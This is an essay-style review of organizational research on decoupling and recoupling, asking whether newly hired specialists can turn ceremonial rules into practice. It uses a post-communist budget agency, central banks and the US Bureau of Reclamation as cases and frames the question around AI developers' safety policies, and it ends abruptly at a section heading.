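# Can new hires make safety policies binding? Professional background and the gap between rules and practice

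## How written rules and practice come apart, and how new staff might join them

In the sociology of organizations, decoupling means adopting a formal policy while practice goes on largely without it. For example, a school adopts the curriculum the state requires, files the lesson plans and orders the textbooks, but its teachers keep teaching what they taught last year. Sociologists have studied such gaps since the 1970s. Some have found that a gap can close years later, after the organization has hired people from a different professional background, meaning different training, earlier employers and occupational values. Others have found that similar newcomers changed very little. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the practical question of whether, and under what conditions, hiring can make a written rule binding.

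These companies publish safety policies in which they list the dangerous capabilities they test their models for, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and set out what they will do when a model reaches one: tighten security, restrict who can use the model, or hold it back. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. People question whether these policies are binding because the developer writes the policy, runs many of the tests, decides what the results mean, and can rewrite the text. The developer also bears the commercial cost if it delays a model while a rival releases one. Developers have hired safety researchers and risk specialists to carry out the policies, so older research on newcomers and ceremonial rules is relevant.

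### Why organizations adopt rules they do not follow

The classic account of decoupling comes from two Stanford sociologists, Meyer and Rowan (1977). *Institutionalized Organizations* distinguishes an organization's formal structure, meaning its official offices, programs and policies, from its day-to-day work. Earlier theorists had assumed that organizations succeed because the formal structure coordinates the work, but researchers who went inside organizations kept finding broken rules and decisions that nobody carried out. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt much of their formal structure because outsiders expect it. Governments, courts, professions and the public have firm ideas about what a proper school or hospital looks like, and an organization that matches those ideas gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the match helps anyone do the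 job. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas myths because people take them for granted, though a myth in this sense may also be good advice.

A ceremonial rule is one that an organization keeps mainly to satisfy outsiders and that has little effect on decisions. Such a rule causes trouble as soon as somebody tries to obey it. General rules fit particular cases badly, and Meyer and Rowan give the example of a government curriculum that does not suit the students being taught. Rules from different outsiders also contradict one another. An organization that refuses a rule loses the support that came with it. If it admits that the rule does not fit its work, or promises to reform later, it concedes that its present structure is wrong.

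Decoupling avoids all of this. Managers keep the rule but stop checking whether the work follows it. They state goals vaguely (hospitals "treat" patients, which is easier to show than curing them), let data on results disappear, and turn inspection into a formality. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, which is more stable for them than relying on inspection. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraud. Staff mostly assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and they work hard behind the scenes to keep things running.

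Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that professions are among the things organizations adopt for show, which is a problem for anyone who hopes specialists will close the gap between rules and practice. They observed that when safety and pollution became public issues, organizations brought in the related professions and programs. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige but gets less teaching for its money. Managers also keep work out of their own sight by delegating it to professionals. On this reading, a newly hired safety specialist is there for show, and anyone who claims otherwise has the burden of proof.

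Meyer and Rowan explained why a gap between rules and practice is useful to organizations in general, but they said less about why one company carries out its policy while another, under the same outside pressure, does not. The management researchers James Westphal and Edward Zajac looked for an explanation in leaders' interests. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), they examined plans that tie a chief executive's pay to the company's long-term results. They found that companies often adopted such a plan without using it, particularly if they had a powerful chief executive or had been doing badly. Early adopters were more likely than late ones to put their plans into use.

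Westphal and Zajac's later study of share buybacks shows the mechanism more plainly. In a buyback plan, a board authorizes the company to buy a stated number of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders. The plan gives no exact date for the purchases, so managers can announce it, buy a small fraction of the shares or none, and keep the cash for acquisitions and perks. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) followed large American corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when investors were pressing for more control over managers. Share prices rose on average when companies announced these plans, and Westphal and Zajac had already found that such gains from other governance policies could last even when the company did not follow through. Companies were more likely to leave a buyback plan unexecuted when top executives had power over the board. They were also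 more likely to do so when experience or social ties had made the powerful people aware that a company could adopt a policy without carrying it out.

Self-interest does not explain every gap between rules and practice. A leader who would lose nothing by obeying a rule may still keep it only on paper because they think it is the wrong way to do the job. Such beliefs are central to András Tilcsik's 2010 study of a post-communist budget agency. Gaps can also arise without anyone deciding to create them. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that companies facing identical pressures decoupled practice from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, some gaps were deliberate and others emerged unplanned.

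The cause of the gap between rules and practice affects what a new hire can do about it. If the cause is confusion, a capable specialist with a clear brief may be enough. If the chief executive benefits from the gap, the specialist needs power over the chief executive, or an ally who has it, and expertise alone provides neither. A gap caused by people's beliefs falls between these two in difficulty, since the specialist might persuade those people or wait for them to retire.

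### Recoupling, and the gap that can remain

Recoupling means bringing practice into line with a policy that an organization had adopted only for show. The word builds on an older image of organizations whose parts connect only loosely, which Karl Weick, and separately James March and Johan Olsen, wrote about in 1976. Meyer and Rowan took "loosely coupled" from them. Tilcsik traces "recoupling" to the sociologist Wendy Espeland, who studied an American dam-building agency. Tim Hallett used it in his 2010 school study, which Carrigan (2020) summarizes in *Inhabited institutionalism*, to describe teachers and administrators who brought their everyday work back into line with policy mandates. Some authors prefer "coupling" when the rule and the work had never matched, which is more exact, but "recoupling" is common for both cases.

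Recoupling can also be brief, lasting only about as long as a lesson. Duncan and Everitt (2022), in *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, studied school principals who had to formally evaluate their teachers under state policy. To spare the teachers stress, the principals often let them, and sometimes helped them, put on a performance that followed district policy during the evaluation but differed from what they did on other days. An outsider who saw only the evaluation records would have thought the school complied fully. Because an organization can have a good record on inspection day without having changed its practice, a claim that new staff made a rule binding needs evidence from ordinary decisions, preferably ones where the organization had to give something up to follow the rule.

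Even if the teachers follow the curriculum every day, the pupils may learn no more than before. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this decoupling between means and ends, in which a policy is carried out but doesn't achieve its purpose. They distinguish it from the gap between policy and practice that earlier writers described, and argue that it has become the more prevalent and consequential problem as demands for accountability and transparency push organizations to do what their policies require. When it is unclear how an activity relates to its goal, monitoring the activity makes internal structures more complex, leads to endless reform, and often diverts money and time from the organization's core goals. Research on corporate social responsibility has since adopted the distinction. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges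 researchers to examine how companies' programs affect the environment and society, and not only whether companies implement them.

Hiring specialists can help close the gap between a written procedure and what staff do, since procedures are much of what specialists know. It is less certain to close the gap between carrying out a procedure and achieving its purpose, because that depends on how well somebody understands the problem. A growing staff with forms, metrics and review stages can hide a poor understanding for a long time. A safety policy could bind an AI developer to run every test on schedule and still protect nobody, because the tests measure the wrong thing and miss the danger.

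### How hiring might make a rule bind

The hypothesis that new staff can recouple a rule is a chain of steps:

1. An organization adopts a rule to satisfy outsiders. Even a rule for show takes work, because somebody has to produce the reports and calculations in a form that the outsiders will accept.
2. The incumbents, the people who hold the deciding posts, lack the skill or the patience for that work, so they hire specialists.
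3. The specialists learned in their training that the rule is the right way to do the job. They believe in it, and they want to apply it to real decisions.
4. Over the years they gain the power to do so, by promotion, by growing in number, or because colleagues come to depend on what they produce.

Written rules can become binding without anyone intending it, because incumbents who hire people to keep up a facade may hire some who take the rules seriously. But this process can fail at any step. An organization can buy its paperwork from consultants who leave once it is written, or hire specialists who have the credentials but don't believe in the rules. The hardest step seems to be for those who do believe in them to gain power, since the incumbents who prefer the rules to stay on paper usually also decide on promotions, budgets and who attends which meeting. If that step fails, the organization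 ends up, as Meyer and Rowan would predict, with a department full of sincere professionals whose work does not affect its decisions.

Research on recruitment gives further reason for pessimism. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that the people in an organization grow more alike over time, because people apply to places that seem to suit them, employers choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who don't fit leave. Jennifer Chatman tested related ideas in *Matching People and Organizations* (1991), which followed 171 new auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms. Recruits whose values already matched the firm's adjusted to it faster. Those who went through the most vigorous socialization, in which a firm teaches newcomers its values and expected conduct, came to fit better than the others. The recruits whose values matched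 most closely were also more satisfied and stayed longer.

Together, these findings suggest that people who disagree with how an organization works are unlikely to be hired, and that those who are hired tend to adapt or leave. Adapting can be gradual and even unconscious. After specialists arrive, what they want or do can drift away from the purpose the organization created their post to serve, until they defend arrangements they would once have objected to.

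It is less clear how far this applies to specialists from another profession. Chatman's auditors were early in their careers and were joining firms run by their own profession. A risk specialist who arrives in mid-career already has professional habits, a reputation among peers elsewhere and other possible employers, which should all slow their adaptation. These advantages also make it easier to resign, so an organization that hires such specialists for their independence may keep the least independent of them.

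### What else could close the gap

People may start to follow a rule after specialists arrive for reasons that have little to do with the specialists. The most obvious is outside enforcement. If courts, regulators or funders begin to punish empty compliance, an organization has reason to change regardless of who works there. Enforcement can also lead to the hiring, which makes their effects very hard to separate. *Legally Mediated Identity* (Espeland 1994) reports that the US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams, began to take a new environmental law seriously only after it saw how powerful a weapon the law gave environmental groups, and after courts had forced agencies to hire new kinds of employees.

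Incumbents may also leave for reasons unrelated to the newcomers, such as retirement, an election defeat, a scandal or a merger. Their replacements may have no attachment to the old way of working, so a rule that was ignored for twenty years can become normal practice within two. Specialists can still matter as a supply of successors, but this is a weaker claim than that they changed the organization from below.

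Change in the wider society could also explain why an organization starts following a rule. A practice that seemed eccentric when the organization adopted the rule may seem like common sense fifteen years later, to existing staff as much as to new hires. In that case, similar organizations that hired no specialists should have changed at about the same time, but a study of a single organization can't show whether they did. Causation can also run the other way, since leaders who have already decided to follow a rule will hire people who know how.

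The case that the specialists changed practice is stronger if practice changed while the law and the leadership stayed the same, and stronger still if there is a record of particular decisions they won against resistance. It also helps to compare units that hired specialists with units that didn't, and to look at what happens after the specialists leave. If a practice then reverts, it probably depended on them. Studies of one organization seldom offer all of this evidence, because the law, the leadership and the staff often change within the same few years.

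## Post-communist state agencies: budget statisticians and central bankers

One of the best-documented cases of new staff turning a paper rule into practice comes from a government agency in a formerly communist country, which the organizational sociologist András Tilcsik described in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010). The agency had about 120 employees and distributed money among some 70 subsidiaries. In 1995, under pressure from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and others, it adopted a formula for setting each subsidiary's funding. For years, senior officers still decided a large part of the budget themselves, and the agency did not use the formula in full until 2005.

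Tilcsik interviewed 17 of the 19 officers whose work was relevant, and read internal documents and audit reports. The documents record what the agency did with its money, so measuring the gap between rule and practice doesn't depend on what anyone remembered or was willing to admit. The explanation for the gap relies more on the interviews.

### A formula alongside the real budget

The agency's staff calculated the formula's figures, and much of the money followed them. But while the rule remained ceremonial, officers distributed nearly 40% of the funds case by case, outside the formula. On average, a subsidiary's funding differed from the formula's result by nearly 60%, which would be almost $60,000 above or below a $100,000 allotment.

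Partial use of a rule is harder to detect than outright neglect. A visitor from the World Bank could have seen a written formula, a set of calculations and a budget partly based on them. To find where payments departed from the formula, the visitor would have had to compare the calculations with the final payments for each subsidiary.

The senior officials had joined the agency before 1990 and had learned budgeting under central planning. They thought a budget called for judgment, because an officer who knew the subsidiaries could take account of circumstances that no formula covered. But the agency still needed people who could run the formula, so after 1995 it recruited people with statistical training. These recruits believed the formula was the proper way to divide the money, fairer and more objective than an official's discretion.

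So the two groups disagreed about what good budgeting was. At the companies in Westphal and Zajac's buyback study, by contrast, powerful executives could gain from not carrying out a plan. Tilcsik's incumbents had principled reasons for resisting the formula. A newcomer could not have won them over just by showing that it was technically sound, because they doubted that even a sound formula was the right tool.

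### How vacancies moved the statisticians up

From 1997 to 2003 the newer officers wrote memos in favor of using the formula, and their superiors ignored them. The newcomers had the technical knowledge, and both official policy and the international organizations that had pressed for it were on their side, but they had no authority to decide a budget.

The agency's mandatory retirement rule changed the statisticians' position. A retirement at the top usually opens more than one post, because someone from the level below moves up and leaves another vacancy, and so on down the hierarchy. The agency had been hiring statisticians since the mid-1990s, so by the time the older officers reached retirement age, many of the people in line to succeed them believed in the formula. Officers who had joined before 1990 held all seven senior posts in 1997, but in 2007 officers who had joined after 1995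 held five of them.

Two senior allies supported the newcomers, and the agency started using the formula in full in 2005, while some incumbents were still there. A 2008 audit found that it was distributing less than 3% of its funds ad hoc, compared with nearly 40% before. This is strong evidence of recoupling, because the change affected ordinary payments and officers gave up a power their predecessors had used every year.

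The alliance with senior people probably also mattered because a newcomer who criticizes an old practice can seem not to understand the job yet. A senior officer is harder to dismiss that way, and can put the subject on the agenda of a meeting the newcomer doesn't attend.

### Five steps, and what can stop them

Tilcsik's account has five steps. The table lists conditions that, judging by the case, would advance or stop each step.

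| Step | What helps | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaders adopt a rule they do not believe in, and carry on as before. | Outsiders control money or approval but seldom see individual decisions. | Outsiders check the decisions themselves, or leaders can afford to refuse the rule. |
| 2. Keeping up the appearance of compliance takes skilled work, so the organization hires. | The rule is technical and needs new calculations every year. | Consultants or existing staff can produce the paperwork. |
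| 3. The recruits bring a belief in the rule with them. | Their training treats the rule as good practice, and several arrive together. | Recruiters select people who fit the old culture, or the recruits adapt or leave. |
| 4. The recruits gain power over decisions. | Incumbents retire, the organization promotes from within, and senior allies help. | Few posts fall vacant, or leaders fill them with people who share their own views. |
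| 5. The recruits apply the rule to real decisions. | The rule is already official, so nobody has to adopt it again. | Those who would lose by it block the change, or the recruits' own views have drifted. |

The second step at the budget agency followed from the formula, which had to produce a figure for each subsidiary. The incumbents hired statisticians to calculate those figures while they themselves continued budgeting. They may not have seen this as a choice about who would run the agency ten years later.

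The fifth step explains why a ceremonial rule can be worth having even while everyone ignores it. The formula had been official since 1995, so when the statisticians reached the senior posts, they only had to stop making exceptions to it. They did not have to campaign for a new policy, persuade the government or negotiate with the lenders. Without a written rule, a group with the same beliefs would have had a harder task.

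The fourth step took the longest. About ten years passed between the adoption of the formula and its full use, and the newcomers had no influence for the first part of that time. Chatman's research on auditors suggests that some people in their position would adapt or leave. Enough of them may have kept their beliefs partly because they had colleagues who shared them, which makes an unpopular view of one's work easier to hold. The work itself may also have helped, since calculating what the formula prescribed regularly reminded them how far the actual budget departed from it.

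### Other explanations for the agency's change

The most serious doubt about Tilcsik's account is that the statisticians may have changed nobody's mind, and the agency may have changed because its old leaders left. The memos failed for six years, until the people who had ignored them reached the age at which they had to retire. Even if those retirements determined when the change came, the earlier hiring still mattered because it determined who was available to succeed them. If the agency had spent those years recruiting people who shared the incumbents' views, the same retirements would have left its way of budgeting unchanged.

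Mandatory retirement is also useful to a researcher because the incumbents left due to age, not because they had lost an argument or a reforming minister had dismissed them. If a minister had removed the senior staff to impose the formula, the minister's wishes would have been the obvious cause. Retirement by age makes that explanation less likely, although someone still chose which officers to promote.

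Professional background is harder to separate from generation. The pre-1990 and post-1995 entrants differed in training, but also in age and in the political system under which they started work. A young lawyer or engineer who joined the agency in 1998 might also have preferred a published formula to an official's discretion, having seen how officials used that discretion under the old regime. Tilcsik's comparison cannot fully rule this out, because the agency's new profession and new generation arrived together. A better comparison would include older statisticians, or young recruits with the traditional training.

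The officers were also interviewed after they knew how the conflicts had ended, and people tend to remember their side of a successful reform as more consistent and farsighted than it was. The audit figures limit this problem because they show how much the practice changed. But they cannot show whether officers in 1998 believed in the formula as firmly as they later said, or whether some came to believe in it once it was clear who would run the agency.

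Tilcsik also studied only one agency, so he could not check whether similar agencies without statisticians moved toward their formulas too. Espeland's study of a dam-building agency supports the mechanism somewhat, though lawsuits were pushing that agency in the same direction. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared many American companies in their study of diversity programs.

Even if the statisticians did cause the change, not everyone was necessarily better off. Once the formula was binding, subsidiaries with unusually high costs were at risk, because officers could no longer use their discretion to make up the difference. Some of those subsidiaries may have been badly run, but others may have had high costs for reasons the formula did not measure. The older officers had such cases in mind when they defended judgment. Their objection was partly a prediction, and the risk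 to high-cost subsidiaries suggests that the prediction was reasonable. A formula can be adjusted for such cases only if someone notices them, and the people most inclined to look for them had retired.

### Central bankers and the profession that trained them

In the budget agency the resistance came from inside, but in post-communist central banks the staff came to believe in the new rule quite early, while many of the politicians around them did not. In *Priests of Prosperity* (2016), the political scientist Juliet Johnson followed these banks through more than 160 interviews in 17 countries over about 15 years, with detailed studies of Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Russia and Kyrgyzstan.

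The rule in this case was central bank independence, meaning that a law protects the central bank from political interference when it sets monetary policy. Such a law typically makes stable prices the bank's main goal, restricts or forbids lending to the government, lets the bank set its own interest rates, and keeps ministers out of its decisions. Supporters argue that politicians like to boost the economy before an election and leave the inflation for later. By the mid-1990s every post-communist government had passed such a law, and about a third had given their central banks more legal independence than Germany's Bundesbank, then the standard for these laws.

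Johnson's *Informed Consent or Inappropriate Bondage?* makes a good case that governments passed their first post-communist central banking laws largely for show, or at least without much belief in what the laws were for. IMF loan conditions can't explain the timing, because only Hungary and Bulgaria had signed standby loan agreements before passing their laws, and most countries had not yet applied for IMF membership. High inflation can't explain it either, since countries with and without serious inflation passed similar laws. So did democratic Poland and autocratic Uzbekistan. Governments copied foreign texts, and Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia all modeled their laws on Germany's. Many governments restricted the central bank's purchases of new government securities before they had issued any. Johnson thinks leaders wanted to look like the leaders of modern sovereign states and hoped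 the laws would attract foreign money.

These laws also created work that hardly anyone in the region could do. Under communism, central banks had mostly kept accounts and supplied money to governments and state enterprises. Now they had to control inflation, run payment systems and regulate new commercial banks, and most also had to introduce a new currency. Johnson's *How Central Banks Changed the World* describes how Kyrgyzstan's Supreme Council called Ulan Sarbanov, a young economist, home from Russia in 1993 to work at the new national bank, which had until recently been a branch of the Soviet one. In 1998, when Sarbanov was 31 and had recently moved to the finance ministry, the president summoned him, talked with him for two hours about the corrupting influence of big money, and told him he would be introduced as governor of the central bank within the hour.

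The statisticians in Tilcsik's study had waited years for their superiors to retire, but at a bank with few qualified people, someone like Sarbanov could reach the top in five years. He and his colleagues had few established professional practices to unlearn. Officials from Western central banks, the IMF and the Bank for International Settlements (a Swiss-based institution serving central banks) were eager to teach them new ones, and spent millions of dollars on courses, visits and resident advisers.

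Western central bankers already formed a close community. They had trained in economics, worked in English, met often, and agreed that central banks should be independent and focus on price stability. A Hungarian central banker told Johnson that you could always pick out the central bankers in a mixed group. Johnson calls their community a "wormhole network", after the hypothetical shortcuts between distant points in space, because a central banker in Bishkek could find it easier to talk to a counterpart in Frankfurt than to a minister across town. These ties helped ideas spread quickly between banks but made it harder for the bankers to learn from critics at home.

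Much of the teaching took place at the Joint Vienna Institute. Five international institutions, led by the IMF, founded it with the Austrian authorities in 1992 to train officials from formerly planned economies (Broome 2010, *The Joint Vienna Institute*). It taught about 23,000 people in roughly its first two decades, and its *JVI Program 2026* reports more than 56,000 alumni, from many parts of government besides central banks. Broome compares the school to a boot camp. Its courses taught techniques and a view of how a market economy ought to work and where the state's role should end. Once officials had absorbed that view, policies that had been open to political argument could look like common sense.

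Broome cautions that an official who takes a course may learn what a policy requires without being able to carry it out at home, or may alter it to suit local conditions. Attendance figures are therefore weak evidence that the courses changed anyone's decisions. They do show that the foreign profession helped form central bankers' beliefs after they were hired, whereas the recruits at Tilcsik's agency seem to have brought theirs from earlier training. An organization may not need to find believers if it can hire capable people without settled views and send them to be taught by the profession whose standards it has adopted.

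In an earlier paper covering 19 countries, Johnson concluded that Western training and technical assistance were the most significant cause of the central banks' convergence in economic ideas, techniques and internal organization. Her interviewees included people who gave the training and people who received it, and both groups may overrate its effect. Her five main cases also come from countries that the international community could reach early and regularly, so they include no untrained central bank for comparison.

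Better evidence comes from comparing central banks with other reforms in the same countries. The prize committee of ASEEES's *Ed A Hewett Book Prize* (2017), an award for books on the region's political economy, pointed out that the IMF and others failed to produce anything like the same uniformity in privatization, farming or pensions. If pressure from lenders had been enough, those reforms should have converged too. Central banking also had a single agreed model and a profession willing to teach it. Central banks were probably also easier to reform, since each is one institution with a limited staff, whereas a land reform affects millions of people who may resist.

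### When politicians did not share the belief

A central bank can lose its independence even if its staff fully believe in it, because parliament writes the law and politicians usually choose the governor. Many governments understood what the law meant in practice only when they wanted growth and public spending and the bank refused to help, keeping interest rates high. The banks were also easy to blame, because the law made them answerable for prices even though these countries' financial markets were so thin that monetary policy often had little or unpredictable effect.

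Between March 2000 and May 2001 Johnson surveyed 86 central bankers in Hungary, 33 in the Czech Republic and 66 in Kyrgyzstan. She asked whether politicians, commercial bankers and the public understood and supported their work, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In all three countries the typical answer about the political executive was a neutral 3 for both understanding and support. Kyrgyz respondents gave a 2 for support from commercial bankers. These answers are the central bankers' impressions rather than politicians' own views, but they show that the staff did not think they had won over the people whose support they needed.

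Slovakia shows that central bankers' expertise could achieve little on its own. In late 1996 the National Bank of Slovakia tightened monetary policy after Vladimír Mečiar's government approved a budget with a planned deficit of 3.7% of GDP. The government put its former deputy finance minister on the bank's board, but the governor, Masar, refused to change course. In October 1997, while Masar was away in Indonesia, the cabinet proposed to amend the central bank law. The amendment would give parliament the power to approve the bank's budget, double the amount of government debt the bank could buy, and expand the board from eight members to ten, five of them appointed on the finance minister's recommendation.

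The proposal for the board would have let the government quickly change who made the decisions, as retirement had done slowly at Tilcsik's agency. Masar argued that the amendment would endanger the currency and that the country needed at least one institution with some autonomy from the government. Parliament approved the first reading anyway, on November 12. The next day an IMF mission published a report criticizing the amendment. Masar dropped most of his domestic arguments and read long passages of the report to parliament, warning of the reaction from the IMF and the credit rating agencies. Slovakia depended on IMF loans, and the two smaller parties in the coalition became nervous. By November 21 parliament had postponed the final vote. It postponed the vote again in December, and the amendment never passed.

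Masar's expert case failed in parliament in the same month that the IMF's objection succeeded there. The bank's staff still contributed. The bank kept monetary policy tight throughout, and its governor quoted the foreign report as soon as it appeared. A governor who shared the government's view of independence would have had no reason to do so. The central bankers' professional ties helped here mainly by connecting the bank to people who could penalize the government.

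The Czech dispute lasted longer and went further. After a currency crisis in May 1997, Prime Minister Václav Klaus resigned, blaming the central bank's tight policy for the crisis and much of his political trouble. The bank's governor, Josef Tošovský, then led a caretaker government for several months, during which the bank adopted a public inflation target. Miloš Zeman, who became prime minister after the 1998 election, blamed the bank for the slow recovery. In 2000 Klaus's and Zeman's parties, otherwise rivals, took a bill meant to bring the central bank law into line with European Union rules and used it to move the law further from them. Under the bill, the bank would have to consult the government on its inflation target and get parliament's approval for its budget, and the government would have to approve the president's choice of governor and board members.

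The IMF, the European Central Bank and the European Commission objected to the bill. President Václav Havel vetoed it, and parliament overrode the veto. When Tošovský left for a post at the Bank for International Settlements in November 2000, Havel appointed Zdeněk Tůma to replace him, and the government challenged the appointment in the Constitutional Court. The government lost, and the court later struck down the new rule on appointments because it violated the bank's constitutional independence. The EU insisted that other parts of the law were incompatible with membership, and a further amendment restored the bank's position in May 2002.

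In its ordinary decisions, the Czech National Bank resisted pressure to loosen monetary policy. A study by Adam Geršl, which Johnson cites, examined articles in the leading Czech financial newspaper from 1997 to 2005. It found that whenever the government, employers or trade unions expressed dissatisfaction with the bank, they wanted looser policy. According to Johnson, the bank kept policy tight during the fight over its independence. Its staff followed the rule when doing so made the bank unpopular and endangered its legal status.

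Johnson nonetheless argues that independence survived mainly because of outside pressure, usually the threat of losing IMF money, the requirements for joining the EU, and fear for the country's reputation with investors. In Russia, where the backlash succeeded, the central bank lost powers and coordinated more closely with the government. Outside pressure therefore protected the law, and the specialists applied it in monthly decisions about interest rates. A legally protected bank that lacked such staff could have set rates to please the minister without any change to the law.

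Johnson borrows the word "decoupling" to describe what this did to some central banks, which looked Western from outside while becoming isolated at home. The term fits less neatly here than it does for the budget formula, because inside the Czech and Slovak banks, practice had come to match the rule. The gap was between the banks, which took the rule seriously, and a political system that had adopted it for other reasons.

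### What binding the rule achieved

Central bank independence was meant to give people stable prices without needless unemployment, but there is little evidence that it did so in these countries. Johnson reports that Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti found a link between legal independence and lower inflation in transition countries only after those countries had liberalized their economies extensively. Loungani and Sheets had earlier found a link using inflation in 1995 alone, but that link disappeared when Cukierman and colleagues used their own measures and a longer period. The 19-country version of Johnson's research found that the central banks had become similar but economic results had not. In *The hidden revolution*, Bakshi criticizes Johnson's book for saying too little about how the banks performed and whether people were better off.

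This resembles the means-ends gap that Bromley and Powell describe, though the laws these studies compare are a poor measure of whether a bank followed its rule in practice. In the book excerpt, Johnson criticizes the training more specifically, saying that the international community committed two sins. First, it taught such a simple form of independence that some new central bankers refused to cooperate with their finance ministries. Interest rates and public spending then worked against each other, which hurt the economy and eventually the banks' independence. Second, it neglected banking supervision, a subject that established central bankers had little interest in and no common view on. The financial crises of 1997–98 and 2007–08 showed how much harm that neglect could do.

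Both mistakes came from what the profession believed, so hiring or training more people of the same kind would not have corrected them. The new central bankers learned from their teachers to pay close attention to inflation and less to bank failures. Any organization that brings in specialists to make a rule binding also takes on their priorities. At Tilcsik's agency, the older budget officers had at least offered a competing view. At the central banks, the strongest competing view came from politicians. The staff distrusted their motives, often with good reason, and so could easily dismiss even sound criticism.

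Johnson's remedy would give central bankers less to decide. She proposes that governments set the inflation target and answer for it publicly, while the central bank decides how to meet it, as in Britain. She also proposes that board members come from a broader range of society than the financial world, and that banks publish the minutes of their meetings. Politicians would then be committed to a goal they chose, and would find it harder to treat the bank as foreign.

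### After the outside pressure eased

If outside pressure was sustaining independence, that independence should have become more fragile once the pressure declined. Czech and Slovak central bankers seem to have expected this. After their countries joined the EU in May 2004, the threat of a failed membership application no longer protected them. They pushed for early adoption of the euro, hoping that European rules would restrain their governments' spending. Epstein and Johnson (2010) found that although central and eastern European states had widely adopted central bank independence, many later balked at meeting the conditions for the euro. Central bankers' support was evidently not enough to secure its early adoption. Epstein and Johnson attribute the differences between countries partly to how sharply each had broken with its old regime and institutions, and partly to how credible the international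 institutions' policies were.

Hungary is a harder test because its central bank was one of the early successes. *It Takes Two to Tango* credits EU pressure with bringing the bank into line with member states' central banks in 2001. A Socialist government later tried and failed to oust the governor, Zsigmond Járai. His successor, András Simor, was at odds with Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government from 2010. In GlobalCapital's *Central Bank Governor of the Year for Emerging Europe 2010* (2010), Simor said he would serve out his term to show politicians that independence was "sacrosanct".

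When Simor's term ended in 2013, Orbán's government replaced him with its economy minister, György Matolcsy. With the government's support, Matolcsy changed the bank's mission within about two years, and it began to use monetary policy to serve the government's national economic goals. *Monetary policy in the service of financial nationalism*, published after Matolcsy had been in office for more than a decade, credits the bank's programs with some achievements but finds that economic nationalism tends to undermine central bank independence, feed political business cycles and overheat the economy.

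A vacancy at the top helped Tilcsik's statisticians because the agency filled its senior posts from a staff whose makeup had changed. At Hungary's central bank, the top post went to an outside politician, and two decades of professional training among the staff did not prevent the bank's mission from changing. So the benefit of retirements depends on who chooses the successors. Years of hiring specialists can eventually change who makes decisions if the agency promotes from within, but an outside authority that fills the top post can bypass those specialists with one appointment.

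A later appointment may move the bank back again. Mihály Varga, who became governor under Orbán, was still in office when a cabinet led by the rival Tisza party took power in 2026. According to Daily News Hungary, he said he wanted good working relations with the new government, that price stability remained the bank's priority, and that the bank would focus more on its core tasks.

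## Environmental staff at the US Bureau of Reclamation

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds and runs dams in the western states, faced outside pressure directly, whereas at the central banks such pressure worked mainly on politicians. A new law required the Bureau to study the environmental harm its projects would do, and environmental groups could sue if a study was poor, so the Bureau hired biologists, sociologists and planners to write better ones. *The Struggle for Water* (1998), by the sociologist Wendy Espeland, describes how these newcomers handled one disputed dam. Espeland saw part of the dispute from inside because she worked for a year as a social analyst on the Bureau's study of the dam.

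### What the law required

President Richard Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on January 1, 1970. It set environmental goals for the whole federal government, but its practical force came from the environmental impact statement, which an agency must prepare before any action that might significantly affect the environment. Espeland explains that the agency must compare several ways of reaching its goal, as well as the option of doing nothing, and predict the consequences of each. It must also publish the statement and respond to comments.

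NEPA does not require the Bureau to choose the least harmful plan. In *Oral History Interviews* (2010), Al Jonez, a fisheries biologist who became head of the Bureau's environmental office, says the law never forbade the Bureau to build anything, and that the Bureau only had to know what a project would do to its surroundings and be willing to accept those effects. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) argues that the law's sponsors lacked the political power to change every agency's priorities directly, so they required agencies to consider a different kind of information.

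An agency could therefore comply for show by deciding to build a dam and then writing a statement that called the damage acceptable. The Bureau's first statement was about six pages long, and Jonez recalls that its writers had no idea what they were supposed to produce. Engineers had dominated the Bureau since its founding in 1902, and many of them saw NEPA as a formality. One manager asked Espeland how they could have known it would be "any different than all the other laws they keep passing". Other agencies were slow too. *NEPA in Practice* cites a study of 65 agencies in which 30 had listed the kinds of action that might cause environmental harm, and 20 had listed the kinds of harm to look for.

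### The engineers, the newcomers and Orme Dam

The disputed Orme Dam was part of the Central Arizona Project, a system of canals, pumps and dams that would bring Colorado River water to the farms and cities of central Arizona. The dam would store that water near Phoenix and control floods. Its reservoir would cover most of the Fort McDowell reservation, where about 400 people lived, most of them Yavapai. The Bureau promoted the dam for about 30 years before it formally acknowledged that the residents were relevant to the decision.

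Espeland calls the engineers who had championed the dam the Old Guard. McCool, reviewing *The Struggle for Water*, describes them as loyal to the Bureau and its traditional political allies. The New Guard were the planners, sociologists, biologists and decision experts whom the Bureau hired after NEPA. They thought good decisions came from comparing options systematically and involving the public. The two groups differed about more than this one dam. Dobbin (1999), in another review of the book, writes that the engineers expected the project to succeed on its technical merits, while the newcomers thought the Bureau also had to build a consensus for it.

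The newcomers started from a weak position. Jonez says the supervisor in one regional office was so unenthusiastic about having a biologist that the new man's desk was out in the hall. At headquarters, each division issued its own instructions on impact statements. When the environmental office tried to replace these with a single set, many people thought it was taking too much control, and the Bureau's commissioner had to approve the change. Jonez says it took at least five years to produce good guidance. By then his office's one real source of power was its ability to take a disagreement to the regional director and then to the commissioner. Other staff knew this and usually preferred to settle.

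### From symbolic compliance to a real comparison

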